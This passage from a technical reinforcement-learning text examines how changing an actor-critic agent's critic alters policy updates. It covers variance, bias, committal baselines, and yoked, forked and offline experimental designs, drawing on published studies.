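E‖ĝ_n − g‖² = ‖bias‖² + v/n

This is a straight line when plotted against 1/n, and it meets the vertical axis at the squared bias. The table compares an unbiased critic that gives v = 16 with a critic that gives v = 4 and a bias of length 0.5.

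| Rollouts per update | Squared error without bias | Squared error with bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.00 | 4.25 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 48 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The biased critic gives more accurate updates below 48 rollouts and less accurate ones above, so a ranking of critics at one batch size may not hold at another. The experimenter should take these measurements before standardization and gradient-norm clipping, because both depend on the noise in the batch and the measurements would no longer fall on a straight line.

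### How noisy real updates are

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured this in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, using PPO and TRPO agents that controlled simulated robots. At several points in training, they computed ten gradients from independent rollouts and averaged the cosine similarity between every two gradients. They also compared gradients estimated from samples of various sizes with a gradient estimated from ten million state-action pairs.

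With the usual batch of about 2,000 steps, the gradients agreed poorly with each other and with the large-sample gradient. The correlation was sometimes zero or negative, yet the agents kept improving. Agreement was worse on Humanoid than on easier tasks and fell as training went on. Longer episodes may explain part of this decline. Ilyas and colleagues note that batches contain fewer complete episodes later in training, and a batch of 2,048 steps holds only about two 1,000-step episodes.

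They then tested how much the critic reduces this noise on two robots, Walker2d and Hopper. The critic fitted its training targets well, but on Walker2d its estimates were off from the true values by about 50%. They compared the critic with a value function fitted to five million state-action pairs from the current policy, and with no value function. The well-fitted value function made the gradients much more consistent than the critic did. At 2,000 steps, the critic made them only slightly more consistent than using no value function. But agents trained without a value function earned just over a tenth as much reward as agents trained with the critic.

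A small gain in cosine can accompany a large gain in reward. The cosine between two independent gradient estimates is roughly ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + v/n), where g is the expected gradient, v is the variance per rollout and n is the number of rollouts. A rise from 0.05 to 0.10 therefore means that the noise-to-signal ratio fell from 19 to 9. Achieving the same reduction with more data would take more than twice as many rollouts per update.

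The critic may also change the direction of the average update. Ilyas and colleagues used λ = 0.95, where the value function also enters the target, although they write that its only purpose is to reduce variance. They measured the cosine between gradients from one estimator, which shows how tightly those gradients cluster around their own average. They also compared gradients with a large-sample gradient, which appears to come from the same estimator. Neither measurement would show whether two critics produce different average updates. Testing this would require the cosine between the average updates under the three value functions, which they don't report. They ask whether the value network has a broader role than reducing variance.

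Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, measured gradients and also retrained agents with a better critic. Their method periodically copies the critic, randomly changes the weights of the copies, half by small amounts and half by large ones, and keeps the version with the lowest error on recent data. They tested it with PPO, DDPG and TD3 on five robot tasks, with 25 runs per method. They report gradients closer to the true one, lower variance and higher returns. Because the gradient's direction and variance improved together, either could have raised the returns. In DDPG and TD3, the actor follows the gradient of Q directly, so a better-fitted critic will almost always change the update direction as well.

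### Where the variance comes from

A critic can reduce only some of the noise in an update. Tucker and colleagues split the variance into three parts:

v = Σ_τ + Σ_a + Σ_s

Σ_τ is the update variance that comes from randomness after the action, Σ_a from which action the policy samples, and Σ_s from which states it visits. A baseline can change only Σ_a, while bootstrapping can also lower Σ_τ by replacing later rewards with an estimate.

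Suppose the one-weight policy chooses L or R with equal probability, and L earns a reward of 1 in 80% of cases and R in 20%. Without a baseline, Σ_τ is 0.04 and Σ_a is 0.0625. Using the true value, 0.5, as the baseline reduces Σ_a to zero but leaves Σ_τ at 0.04, so no other baseline would make the updates steadier.

Measuring Σ_τ requires a simulator that can return to a stored state. The experimenter runs two independent rollouts from that state, starting with the same action, to get advantage estimates Â and Â′. The product ÂÂ′ averages to the square of the expected advantage, so Â² − ÂÂ′ averages to the variance due to randomness in the rollouts. Multiplying this difference by the squared gradient of log π gives Σ_τ. A similar procedure with newly sampled actions gives Σ_a.

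On Humanoid with full discounted returns, Σ_τ was much larger than Σ_a after subtracting the true value. With GAE, Σ_τ was lower, and a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped. But the learned baselines left far more variance than perfect ones, whether or not they took the action as input. Tucker and colleagues conclude that fitting V better would reduce the variance much more than adding the action to the baseline.

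The usual critic fit poorly partly because the tasks end after a fixed time and it doesn't receive the time remaining as an input. The paper introduces a critic that predicts an average reward per step, multiplies it by the discounted time remaining and adds a second output as a correction. TRPO with this critic beat the other versions on three robots, with five seeds each. The paper describes the change as adding no bias, but this comparison used GAE at λ = 0.95, where a more accurate V also shifts the average update, so lower variance may not fully explain the improvement.

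Their review of other groups' code also shows how easily such measurements go wrong. Stein control variates, an action-dependent baseline, had been reported to reduce variance by up to six orders of magnitude over ordinary baselines. Tucker and colleagues traced this to a poorly fitted value function and found that adding an ordinary state-dependent baseline reduced the variance about as much. The code for another method, LAX, measured the variance of an estimator that neither of the compared algorithms used. After Tucker and colleagues corrected the code, LAX did no better than a state-dependent baseline on a pendulum-balancing task.

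An experimenter can guard against such errors by computing the measured update with the same function that trains the actor. Comparing that update with the change in the actor's weights after one plain gradient step would catch most discrepancies.

### Retraining to find the cause

Measurements at a checkpoint describe the next update but don't show whether a difference matters after thousands of updates. To test that, the experimenter can remove one of the two differences and retrain.

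Enlarging the batch reduces the variance of the policy update but not its bias. If altering the critic quadruples the variance, batches four times as large bring it back to the level with an intact critic. Agents with an intact critic also need to be trained with large batches, since batch size may change the policy regardless of the critic. Suppose agents with an intact critic reach the coin in 60% of test levels when trained with small batches and 62% with large ones, while agents with an altered critic reach it in 40% with small batches and 58% with large ones. The larger batches shrink the effect of altering the critic from 20 points to 4, so most of that effect came from sampling noise.

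The number of updates must stay the same when the batch size increases. Many PPO implementations split each batch into fixed-size minibatches, so a larger batch would produce more updates unless the minibatches grow with it. Only the actor should train on the extra rollouts, because they would also improve the critic. Ilyas and colleagues warn that better gradient estimates can require lower learning rates and can lead to degenerate behaviour, so the large batches are worth running at two or three learning rates.

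The reverse test adds noise to the intact arm until its variance matches that of the altered arm. The simplest way is to give it smaller batches, but these also contain fewer kinds of situation, which Suau's corridor experiment suggests can matter by itself. Alternatively, the program can add a fresh random number with mean zero to the baseline at every step. If S is the sum of the squared lengths of ∇_θ log π over a rollout, averaged over rollouts, the noise needs a variance of

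σ² = (v_altered − v_intact) / S

These quantities change with the policy, so the experimenter has to remeasure them periodically. If training with the added noise produces the same policy as the altered arm, higher variance is enough to explain the change.

Correcting the direction is harder, because raising λ to 1 removes the critic's bias but adds variance. It is cleaner to use two critics in GAE, one for the baseline and one for the later states in the target:

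| | Intact critic in the target | Altered critic in the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Intact critic as baseline** | Ordinary training | Direction can change, and usually the variance too |
| **Altered critic as baseline** | Only the noise in the updates changes | Both effects of the altered critic |

If the policy changes only in the right-hand column, and a larger batch doesn't undo the change, the change comes from the update direction. When the critics' average outputs differ, mixing them adds an offset to the advantages that neither critic produces alone. The experimenter can avoid this by shifting the baseline critic's outputs so that their average on earlier data matches the target critic's.

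The repair of Q-Prop described earlier, which removed its lead over TRPO, is a published test of this kind.

### Same mean and variance, different policies

Two critics can give updates with the same average and variance and still lead to different policies. Chung and colleagues show this with a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and two actions. The better action always earns 1 and the worse one always earns 0. As in the earlier examples with a one-weight policy, θ is the log-odds of the better action and p is its probability.

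They use the natural policy gradient, which adjusts the ordinary gradient for how strongly the weights affect the action probabilities. For this policy, that means dividing the ordinary update by p(1 − p). With baseline b, the change in θ, before multiplying by the step size, is (1 − b)/p after the better action and b/(1 − p) after the worse one. The average is (1 − b) + b = 1 for any baseline. At p = 0.5 the updates are:

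| Baseline | After the better action | After the worse action | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +4 | −2 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | +4 | 1 | 9 |

Baselines of −1 and 2 both give updates of +4 or −2 with equal probability, but the action that produces +4 under one baseline produces −2 under the other. Both rewards exceed a baseline of −1, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. Both rewards fall below a baseline of 2, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat it, which they call non-committal behaviour.

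The difference starts to matter at the second update. Suppose the step size is 0.5 and the first update was −2, which is equally likely with either baseline. The probability of the better action is now 0.27, so the agent will probably choose the worse action next. If it does, a baseline of −1 lowers the better action's probability to 0.16, while a baseline of 2 raises it to 0.59.

With a baseline of −1, an agent that chooses the wrong action first by chance can keep choosing it forever. Each wrong choice makes the next more likely, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.73, 0.84, 0.91 and so on. These approach 1 so quickly that their product over infinitely many steps is about 0.24, so at this step size nearly a quarter of agents would never try the better action. Chung and colleagues prove that the probability of never trying it is above zero for any fixed negative baseline and constant step size.

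They simulated 100 agents for 200 steps at each of three step sizes, using a baseline of −1. The agents settled on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs as the step size increased.

### Keeping the variance equal throughout training

The two fixed baselines have equal variance only at p = 0.5. At p = 0.27, the variance is 15.2 with a baseline of −1 and 8.2 with a baseline of 2, so the difference in variance could still explain the failures. Chung and colleagues remove this difference with a baseline that changes with the policy. The minimum-variance baseline here is b* = 1 − p, and they train with b* + ε. The update is then 1 − ε/p after the better action and 1 + ε/(1 − p) after the worse one. Its variance is ε²/(p(1 − p)), so ε and −ε give the same variance at every p.

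At p = 0.27 with ε = −1.5, the worse action gives an update of −1.05 and the better one gives +6.58. With ε = +1.5, the updates are +3.05 and −4.58, respectively. The two distributions are mirror images around their common mean. With a negative ε, a poor policy gets frequent small updates in the wrong direction and rare large ones in the right direction, so the agent stays with the worse action if the rare updates never occur.

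Chung and colleagues prove that the outcome changes when ε crosses −1 or 1:

- With ε below −1, the policy can converge to the worse action.
- With ε between −1 and 1, it converges in probability to the better action.
- With ε of 1 or more, θ eventually passes any level one might choose, but it may fall back.

The boundary is at −1 because, in the formula for the worse action, 1 + ε/(1 − p) approaches 1 + ε as p approaches zero. With ε = −0.9 this limit is positive, so even an agent that draws only the worse action eventually starts moving back towards the better one. With ε = −1.1 the update is always negative, and the agent may never recover.

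### When the lowest variance is the wrong choice

In the two-armed bandit, the minimum-variance baseline works perfectly. With three actions it can fail where a noisier baseline succeeds. Chung and colleagues prove this for rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Suppose the policy has drifted to the middle action and chooses it 98% of the time, with 1% for each of the others. The natural gradient then gives these results:

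| Baseline | Its value | Update to the middle action's weight when chosen | Variance, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-variance | 0.50 | +0.20 | 1 |
| True value of the state | 0.696 | +0.004 | 1.16 |
| Between the two best rewards | 0.85 | −0.15 | 1.50 |

With the minimum-variance baseline, nearly every step makes the agent more likely to choose the middle action. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 is higher than the middle action's reward, and every step raises the best action's probability, whichever action the agent draws. Chung and colleagues prove that with such a baseline the agent converges to the best action with probability 1. With the minimum-variance baseline, it can converge to a worse action.

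Chung and colleagues also trained agents whose initial policy chose the worthless action 88% of the time and the best one less than 1% of the time. Some of the 15 runs with the minimum-variance baseline ended at the middle action, as did some with a baseline 0.5 lower. All the runs with a baseline 0.5 above the minimum-variance one reached the best action. So did all the runs with the true value as the baseline, though some of these learned slowly. The true value tends to lie above the minimum-variance baseline during training, which Chung and colleagues think helps explain why the true value works well in practice.

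### Problems with many states

For a test with many states, Chung and colleagues used a ten-by-ten gridworld divided into four rooms. The agent starts in one corner room. The two neighbouring rooms contain goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the far room contains a goal worth 1, which is still the best goal after discounting. They computed exact Q-values at every update, so errors in a learned critic could not affect the results. They again compared b* + ε with b* − ε, using the natural gradient and 50 runs per setting.

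Lower baselines made the policy's entropy fall faster, and some agents settled on poor policies early. With ε = −1, the agents got stuck on policies that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines kept entropy up and led to higher returns, although the agents didn't fully converge to the best policy.

The results with the ordinary policy gradient, which is closer to what PPO uses, were less clear. In the four rooms, the sign of ε made little difference. When Chung and colleagues instead scaled ε to the differences between action values, the higher baselines again kept entropy up, but returns fell. They say the difference between the two kinds of gradient is not fully understood. In a smaller gridworld with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far goal worth 1, higher baselines helped agents with the ordinary gradient find the far goal. Those baselines were constants, so the variance of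 the updates wasn't equal.

The ordinary gradient also has a stronger convergence guarantee. Chung and colleagues prove that, in the two-armed bandit, it converges in probability to the better action with any baseline. But convergence can be very slow, and some of their agents with negative baselines stayed near the worse action. A committal critic may therefore still change an agent's policy when training stops.

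### How aggressively a baseline lets the policy commit

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* shows that the variance of the natural gradient update grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, with or without the true value as a baseline. Even so, the policy reaches the best action with probability 1 when the baseline is used, but can converge to a bad action without it. The paper therefore argues that variance reduction can't explain the difference, and attributes it to how aggressive the updates are.

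The committal rate introduced earlier measures this. Suppose an agent keeps drawing the same action a. Without a baseline, each draw adds at least a constant amount to the action's weight, so after t draws the weight has grown at least in proportion to t. The probability of choosing any other action then shrinks exponentially, and the committal rate is infinite.

When the baseline is the true value, the advantage of action a shrinks as the policy chooses a more often, because the state's value approaches the reward for a. The weight on a then grows only as log t, so the probability of the other actions falls no faster than 1/t, which is a committal rate of 1.

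This rate is the boundary case. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the agent is certain to draw another action eventually. With exponential shrinkage, the sum is finite, and the agent may never draw another one.

A policy can take a long time to move away from a suboptimal action. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action was worth about 0.97 and the second-best 0.95. The policy started with 88% probability on the second-best action and took about eight million updates to move away from it.

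The proof assumes that the baseline is the exact value of the current policy, and the paper leaves learned baselines as an open question. A frozen critic can easily violate this assumption, because its values will often be too low if the policy improves after the freeze. Suppose the critic's value for a state is 0.1 too low. As the policy converges to one action there, that action's advantage approaches 0.1 instead of zero. Under the natural gradient, the weight again grows in proportion to t, and the guarantee no longer holds.

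A critic taken from a stronger agent discourages the policy from repeating the actions it has just taken, because the critic's values are too high for the current policy. A critic from a weaker agent has the opposite effect. Critics frozen early and late in training could therefore lead to different policies at λ = 1, even if the average update and its variance are the same.

### Testing for committal behaviour

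The average advantage in each state is a natural way to detect a committal critic. It is close to zero when the baseline is accurate. If it is positive, the agent reinforces most of what it does, and if it is negative, the agent discourages most of what it does. Averaging over groups of similar states is better than averaging over the whole batch, where errors in opposite directions would cancel. Because the errors can differ between states, subtracting the batch mean from the advantages removes only the part of the error that the states share.

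Increasing the batch size doesn't separate the effects of committal behaviour from those of ordinary noise, because both fade. The offset contributes to each update in proportion to the batch average of ∇_θ log π, which approaches zero as the batch grows.

A mirrored baseline can separate the effect of update direction from that of update variance. If the altered critic exceeds the minimum-variance baseline in a state, the mirrored baseline falls below it by the same amount. Both produce updates with the same mean and variance, so if they lead to different policies, variance alone can't be the reason.

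The exact minimum-variance baseline is hard to compute for a large network. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, derive it for multi-step problems and find that the value function usually reduces variance about as much, although they construct examples where it is arbitrarily worse. A practical substitute is to mirror around a well-fitted value function V, using 2V − V_altered as the baseline. The experimenter should confirm at several checkpoints that the two arms have equal variance. At λ < 1, the mirrored values should replace only the baseline, not the values in the target, because changing the target also changes the average update.

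### From test results to conclusions

The table combines the measurements with the retraining tests. Its first column compares the average updates under the intact and altered critics at several checkpoints, because two critics can produce similar updates early in training and different ones later.

| Average updates | Retraining results | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | A larger batch removes the change in policy, matched noise reproduces it, and the mirrored baseline gives the same policy | Higher variance |
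| Same | A larger batch removes the change, but the mirrored baseline gives a different policy | Committal or non-committal behaviour |
| Different | The change survives a larger batch but disappears with the intact critic in the target | Update direction |
| Different | A larger batch removes part of the change, and the intact critic in the target removes the rest | Direction and sampling noise together |
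| Different | A larger batch removes the change, but the intact critic in the target doesn't | Sampling noise, with the mirrored baseline needed to tell variance from committal behaviour |
| Same | The change survives a larger batch | Clipping, the optimizer or shared layers, or a difference in direction between the measured checkpoints |
| Same or different | The arms differ no more than seeds within an arm do | No detectable effect on the policy |

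## Holding exploration and training data fixed

Changing the critic also changes the data the agent learns from, because the first altered update produces a slightly different policy, which then collects different rollouts for later updates. A committal baseline can change exploration in this way even when the average update is correct. Two trained agents may therefore differ because they learned from different data, regardless of how their critics evaluated it.

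Suppose some CoinRun levels have a coin on a ledge. After a few updates, agents with the intact critic climb the ledge in 2% of episodes on these levels, and agents with an altered critic do so in 0.2%. A batch of 100 such episodes then has an 87% chance of including at least one visit to the ledge with the intact critic, but only an 18% chance with the altered one. The altered agents may never learn to collect these coins, even if their critic would have assigned the ledge the correct value.

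Several designs limit this confound:

| Design | What stays the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short fork | The starting actor and the first rollouts | Covers only a few updates |
| Yoked run | The whole data stream, which another agent collects | Many agents learn poorly from another agent's data |
| Crossed design | Two data streams, each used with both critics | Needs four sets of yoked runs |
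| Fixed dataset | All the data, collected before training | The agent can't correct its errors by acting |

### Forking from one checkpoint

The last section compared the updates that two critics would give on the same rollouts, without applying them. In a fork, the experimenter applies those updates by making two copies of a saved actor and its optimizer state, collecting one batch, and training each copy with a different critic's advantages. Both copies start from the policy that collected the batch, so the batch favors neither, and any difference between them comes from the critics. The KL divergence between the copies on a fixed set of states measures the size of that difference.

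One batch rarely changes behaviour much, so the experimenter can keep training the two copies after the fork, once with each copy collecting its own rollouts and once with both using the rollouts of one copy. If the copies diverge much faster with their own rollouts, most of the critic's effect probably comes through the data. The experimenter should fork from several checkpoints, but can't add up the results to predict a full run, because later updates may undo or magnify an early difference.

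### Why PPO can't share data for long

In the version with shared rollouts, one copy soon learns from data that its own policy would not have produced. Let π be the learner's policy and μ the policy that collected the data. To make the learner's average update correct, the program can multiply each episode's gradient by an importance weight:

w = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / μ(a_t|s_t)

The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, as *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes. The weighted update is unbiased if μ has a nonzero probability of taking any action that π might take.

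The problem is the variance of the weights. Suppose μ chooses between two actions with equal probability in every state, while π chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared weight for one step is 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04. Over an episode of T steps it is 1.04^T, which is about 50 for 100 steps and 2,550 for 200. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) recommends tracking the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which measures how many episodes effectively contribute to the update. In this example, 1,000 episodes of 100 steps are worth about 20 on-policy ones. At 200 steps, the same calculation gives less than one.

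The variance of the weights may not be apparent from the logs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which it rises from 2.8 at 4 steps to 5.8 billion at 64. An estimate from 100,000 simulated episodes put the 64-step variance below the 32-step variance, because the episodes with enormous weights were too rare to appear in the sample.

PPO avoids the product by using only the probability ratio for the current action. This ratio doesn't correct for the different states that the two policies visit, as *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. It also doesn't correct for μ's later actions, which affect the rewards after a_t.

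Both errors are small when the policies are close. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter language model with GRPO on rollouts that were up to 32 updates old. With clipped ratios, the model scored about as well as with fresh data. Ignoring the age of the data, or using the ratios without clipping, lowered the score by 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points. Each version had only two seeds. The old data also came from the model's own recent policy, whereas the policies of two yoked agents can diverge throughout a run.

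Clipping also biases a yoked PPO run. If the learner is 1.5 times as likely as the collecting agent to choose an action, the ratio is already above the upper limit, so a positive advantage has no effect on that action, but a negative advantage still lowers its probability. The reverse happens when the ratio is below the lower limit. Clipping removes only the gradients that would take the learner further from the collecting agent. It therefore pulls the learner towards that agent's policy whichever critic the learner has, which could hide a real difference between two critics.

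Long yoked runs therefore suit off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning and soft actor-critic, which can train on another agent's data without importance weights, though they may not learn well from it.

### The tandem experiments

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this with pairs of Double-DQN agents. Double-DQN trains a network to estimate Q for every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves. It has no separate actor, so one network is both critic and policy. The design follows a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movement developed adequate vision.

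In each pair, the active agent played the game and the passive agent added no data. The two networks started from different random weights and trained on identical batches in the same order for 200 million steps. The experiment covered 57 Atari games with three seeds each.

The passive agents generally did much worse, although the active agents had learned from the same data. After 100 million steps, the active and passive networks gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over the games. Their value estimates were mostly similar for the actions the active agent took, and less similar for other actions. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the error grew during training.

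The 75% figure is hard to interpret by itself. Two agents picking at random among four actions would also disagree 75% of the time, and in Pong many choices have no lasting consequences. As with the KL divergence, the useful comparison is with the disagreement between two active agents that differ only in their seeds.

In the forked version, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained active agent. The team then froze the active agent, which kept playing and supplying data, and continued to train the copy. The copy's performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games, even though the data came from its own starting policy, which seems like the best possible case. When the copy trained instead on the active agent's last million stored steps, it declined more slowly.

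The likely cause is that the data contain few examples of the actions the active agent avoids. The passive network has to estimate their values from the values of other actions, and if an estimate is too high, the network takes that action in the test. An active agent that overestimates an action will try it, get a poor result and correct the estimate.

Several results support this explanation. Passive agents did relatively better when the active agent took more random actions, and extra training on the same data made them worse. When the passive agent shared all but the last layer of its network with the active agent, it did about as well as the active agent.

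### Giving the passive agent the active agent's targets

Bootstrapping could also have caused the failure, because the passive agent was learning from its own wrong estimates. Double-DQN trains Q(s,a) towards the target

r + γ Q̄(s′, a*)

where a* is the action that the current network rates highest in the next state, and Q̄ is a slightly older copy of that network. The team replaced the passive agent's Q̄, its choice of a*, or both with the active agent's. With both replaced, the two networks received exactly the same targets throughout training.

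Passive agents trained on these targets no longer overestimated values compared with the active agents, but the performance gap shrank only a little. The passive agents still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it. They also removed bootstrapping entirely by training the forked copy to predict observed returns. Its prediction error fell as expected, but its play still collapsed.

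This experiment comes close to swapping in another run's critic. The targets were good enough to train the active agent, yet the recipient failed. If the recipient also learned from another run's data, poor performance after a swap is therefore weak evidence that the swapped-in critic was bad.

Each target covers only the action in the data, which helps explain why good targets weren't enough. In another test, the passive network learned to match the active network's values for every action in each state. This made the gap much smaller and closed it in some games. An experimenter who gives a yoked agent another critic's values should therefore record whether the agent receives them for all actions or only for those in the data.

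### An intact critic on the same data

Because yoking itself does harm, an experimenter should compare a yoked agent that has an altered critic with a second yoked agent that has an intact one, not with the active agent that collected the data. Ostrovski and colleagues made this kind of comparison in the tandem setting by giving some passive agents QR-DQN, a method that estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. These agents did much better than the ordinary passive agents in some games and worse in others. Data collection can't explain these differences because none of the passive agents collected their own data.

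The intact and altered yoked agents should share a new set of initial weights, different from the active agent's. If the intact yoked agent started with the active agent's weights and used the same batches and random numbers, it would repeat the active agent's run and suffer no harm from yoking. The altered agent would diverge at its first update and then suffer the full harm. Even a tiny difference in starting weights can be enough to cause this harm. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed a small amount of another initialization into a yoked agent's starting weights, and its performance eventually fell well below the active agent's, though they tried this with only one seed.

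A crossed design adds a second data stream, from an active agent that trains with the altered critic. New agents with each critic then learn from each stream. In this invented example, the numbers are the share of test levels in which the agent gets the coin:

| | Data from an agent with the intact critic | Data from an agent with the altered critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Yoked agent, intact critic** | 0.45 | 0.30 |
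| **Yoked agent, altered critic** | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Suppose the active agents score 0.60 with the intact critic and 0.35 with the altered one. Altering the critic lowers the yoked agents' score by 5 points on either data stream, and switching to the altered agent's data lowers it by 15 with either critic. An experimenter who compared the active agent at 0.60 with the yoked agent at 0.40 would report an effect of 20 points, of which 15 come from yoking.

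Chen and colleagues ran part of a crossed design, but they copied the world model between agents instead of the critic. They used DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its actor and critic on imagined episodes that the model generates. In one arm, the yoked agent received a copy of the active agent's model at every training step, while its actor and critic started from another seed. It did almost as well as the active agent on some tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop, but remained much worse on others, including one with a four-legged robot. Copying the active agent's critic at every step instead would show how much of the harm comes from the yoked agent's own value estimates. The experiment fixed only the real data, though, because each actor still generated its own imagined episodes.

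### Letting yoked agents collect some data

An experimenter can reduce the harm by letting the yoked agent act some of the time. In Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments, passive agents improved substantially when 10–20% of their training data came from their own play, and the gap disappeared at 50%. Chen and colleagues found, across 31 tasks with three seeds each, that 10% was generally enough for agents that started with the active agent's full dataset. But the agents then train on different data, which brings back part of the confound.

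In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained two agents on the same batches from a shared store of experience, but one agent acted in 90% of the episodes and the other in 10%. Over 55 Atari games with five seeds, the agent that acted less did significantly worse. Both had the same coverage of states and actions, so the gap must come from how much of the data each agent had collected itself.

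This suggests a symmetrical design for testing critics. Two agents, one with the intact critic and one with the altered critic, each act in half of the episodes and learn from all of them. Neither agent is more passive than the other, so if the critics made no difference, the two should do equally well on average. Both may still learn less well than an agent training alone, as Lin and colleagues found for agents that shared data in groups of ten. The drop in performance was smaller in smaller groups.

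### Fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, every agent trains on the same recorded data, so an experimenter can vary the critic without affecting exploration. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) did 15,488 offline training runs in eight environments for *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They trained a value function first and then trained a policy from it, so the policy couldn't affect the values. They also varied the amount of data for each stage separately. Adding data for the value function alone amounts to swapping in a better-trained critic while the policy's training data stay fixed.

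The team compared three ways of getting a policy from the same value function. Weighted copying imitates the recorded actions, weighting those with higher advantages more heavily. Penalized climbing adjusts the actor to output actions with higher Q, but penalizes departures from the recorded behaviour. The third method samples several actions from a policy trained to imitate the data and takes the one with the highest Q. The table gives average scores for two environments and two kinds of value function. SARSA estimates values for the policy that collected the data, and IQL approximates the values of the best policy the data support.

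| Environment and value function | Weighted copying | Penalized climbing | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walking robot, SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Large ant maze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large ant maze, SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the walking robot, the choice of value function hardly affected the score, but the way the actor used it changed the score by up to 99 points. In the ant maze, where rewards are sparse and paths are long, no method could learn a useful policy from the SARSA values. Park and colleagues found the walking robot's pattern more often and concluded that policy learning is often the main bottleneck.

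In another maze, weighted copying improved only with more policy data, however strongly the team weighted the advantages. Penalized climbing with a weak penalty improved mostly with more value data. So a better critic can have almost no effect under one actor rule and a large effect under another. PPO also uses the critic to weight recorded actions, but its weights can be negative, so these results may not apply to it.

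Agents trained on the same dataset can still visit different states in the test. Park and colleagues continued training offline agents with new interaction and compared their actions with an expert's. In many environments, the agents' error stayed flat on states from the dataset but fell on states they visited. An experimenter should compare policies on the dataset's states as well as in the test, because a small difference on the dataset's states can lead agents to unfamiliar states where they behave very differently.

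Later work limits the conclusion about bottlenecks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained standard methods on four very long robot tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps and more flexible policies. Performance still stopped improving far below a perfect score. They attribute much of this to value errors that accumulate over many bootstrapped steps. In a simple task that requires a long sequence of correct actions, one-step bootstrapping deteriorated faster than 64-step bootstrapping as the sequence grew longer.

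*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that the value error at a state equals the sum of the one-step errors along the rest of the trajectory. If each step is off by 0.001 in the same direction, the value 1,000 steps from the end is off by 1. A critic with a low training loss may therefore be badly wrong at the start of an episode.

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint from a team at the company Simplexity Robotics, went further and kept the actor fixed too. It learned only to imitate the data. At test time it proposed several actions, and a separately trained critic chose among them. These are success rates in percent:

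| Task | Actor alone | With IQL critic | With transitive critic | With Q-learning critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 1 | 84 | 54 | 87 |
| Two cubes | 6 | 79 | 26 | 61 |
| Large ant maze | 25 | 34 | 49 | 41 |

The transitive critic builds values for long paths from those for shorter ones. Since the proposals come from the same imitation actors, the differences between the last three columns come from the critics and how well each suits the task. This comparison cleanly measures how useful a critic's rankings are, but because the critic selects the actions, it doesn't measure how training with a critic changes an actor.

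An actor trained with an IQL critic in the ordinary way reached only 28% on the puzzle, which suggests that it had learned only some of the distinctions its critic could make. When the team also let the critic choose among this actor's proposals, the actor scored 64% to 72%, compared with at most 78% for the imitation actor. Most of the advantage on this task therefore came from letting the critic choose at test time.

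### When to leave the data route open

Whether to fix the data depends on the question. A developer who wants to know how agents will turn out with a cheaper critic should let each agent collect its own data, because the agents they train will do so too. If the cheaper critic makes agents explore less and they never find the ledge, that is part of its effect, and fixing the data would hide it.

Fixed data suit a narrower question, such as whether a critic that rates the wall highly teaches an actor to go there when the actor sees the same coins and walls as every other agent. In the crossed example, altering the critic lowers performance by 25 points in ordinary training and 5 points on fixed data. The 20-point difference can't all be attributed to exploration, because yoked agents learn less overall and may be too weak to show the critic's full effect.

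For PPO, a practical compromise is to give every arm the same situations instead of the same actions. All arms can train on the same sequence of levels, with a fixed share of episodes starting beside the ledge. Each agent still chooses its own actions, so its data remain on-policy, but every arm encounters the coins that distinguish the candidate goals. If the arms then behave alike in the test, they probably differed originally because some lacked contact with those coins.

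## Other routes from the critic to the policy

Altering the critic can change the policy even if the advantages and training data stay the same. In many implementations, the actor and critic share layers, an optimizer or a gradient-norm limit, so a change to the critic's training also affects the actor's. By contrast, PPO's clipping and some stopping rules respond to the advantages, and they make the average update depend on how noisy the advantages are.

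### Features that the value loss trains

When the actor and critic share early layers, the value loss also trains the features that the actor's output layer, or head, uses. Freezing the whole critic therefore removes part of the training that shapes those features.

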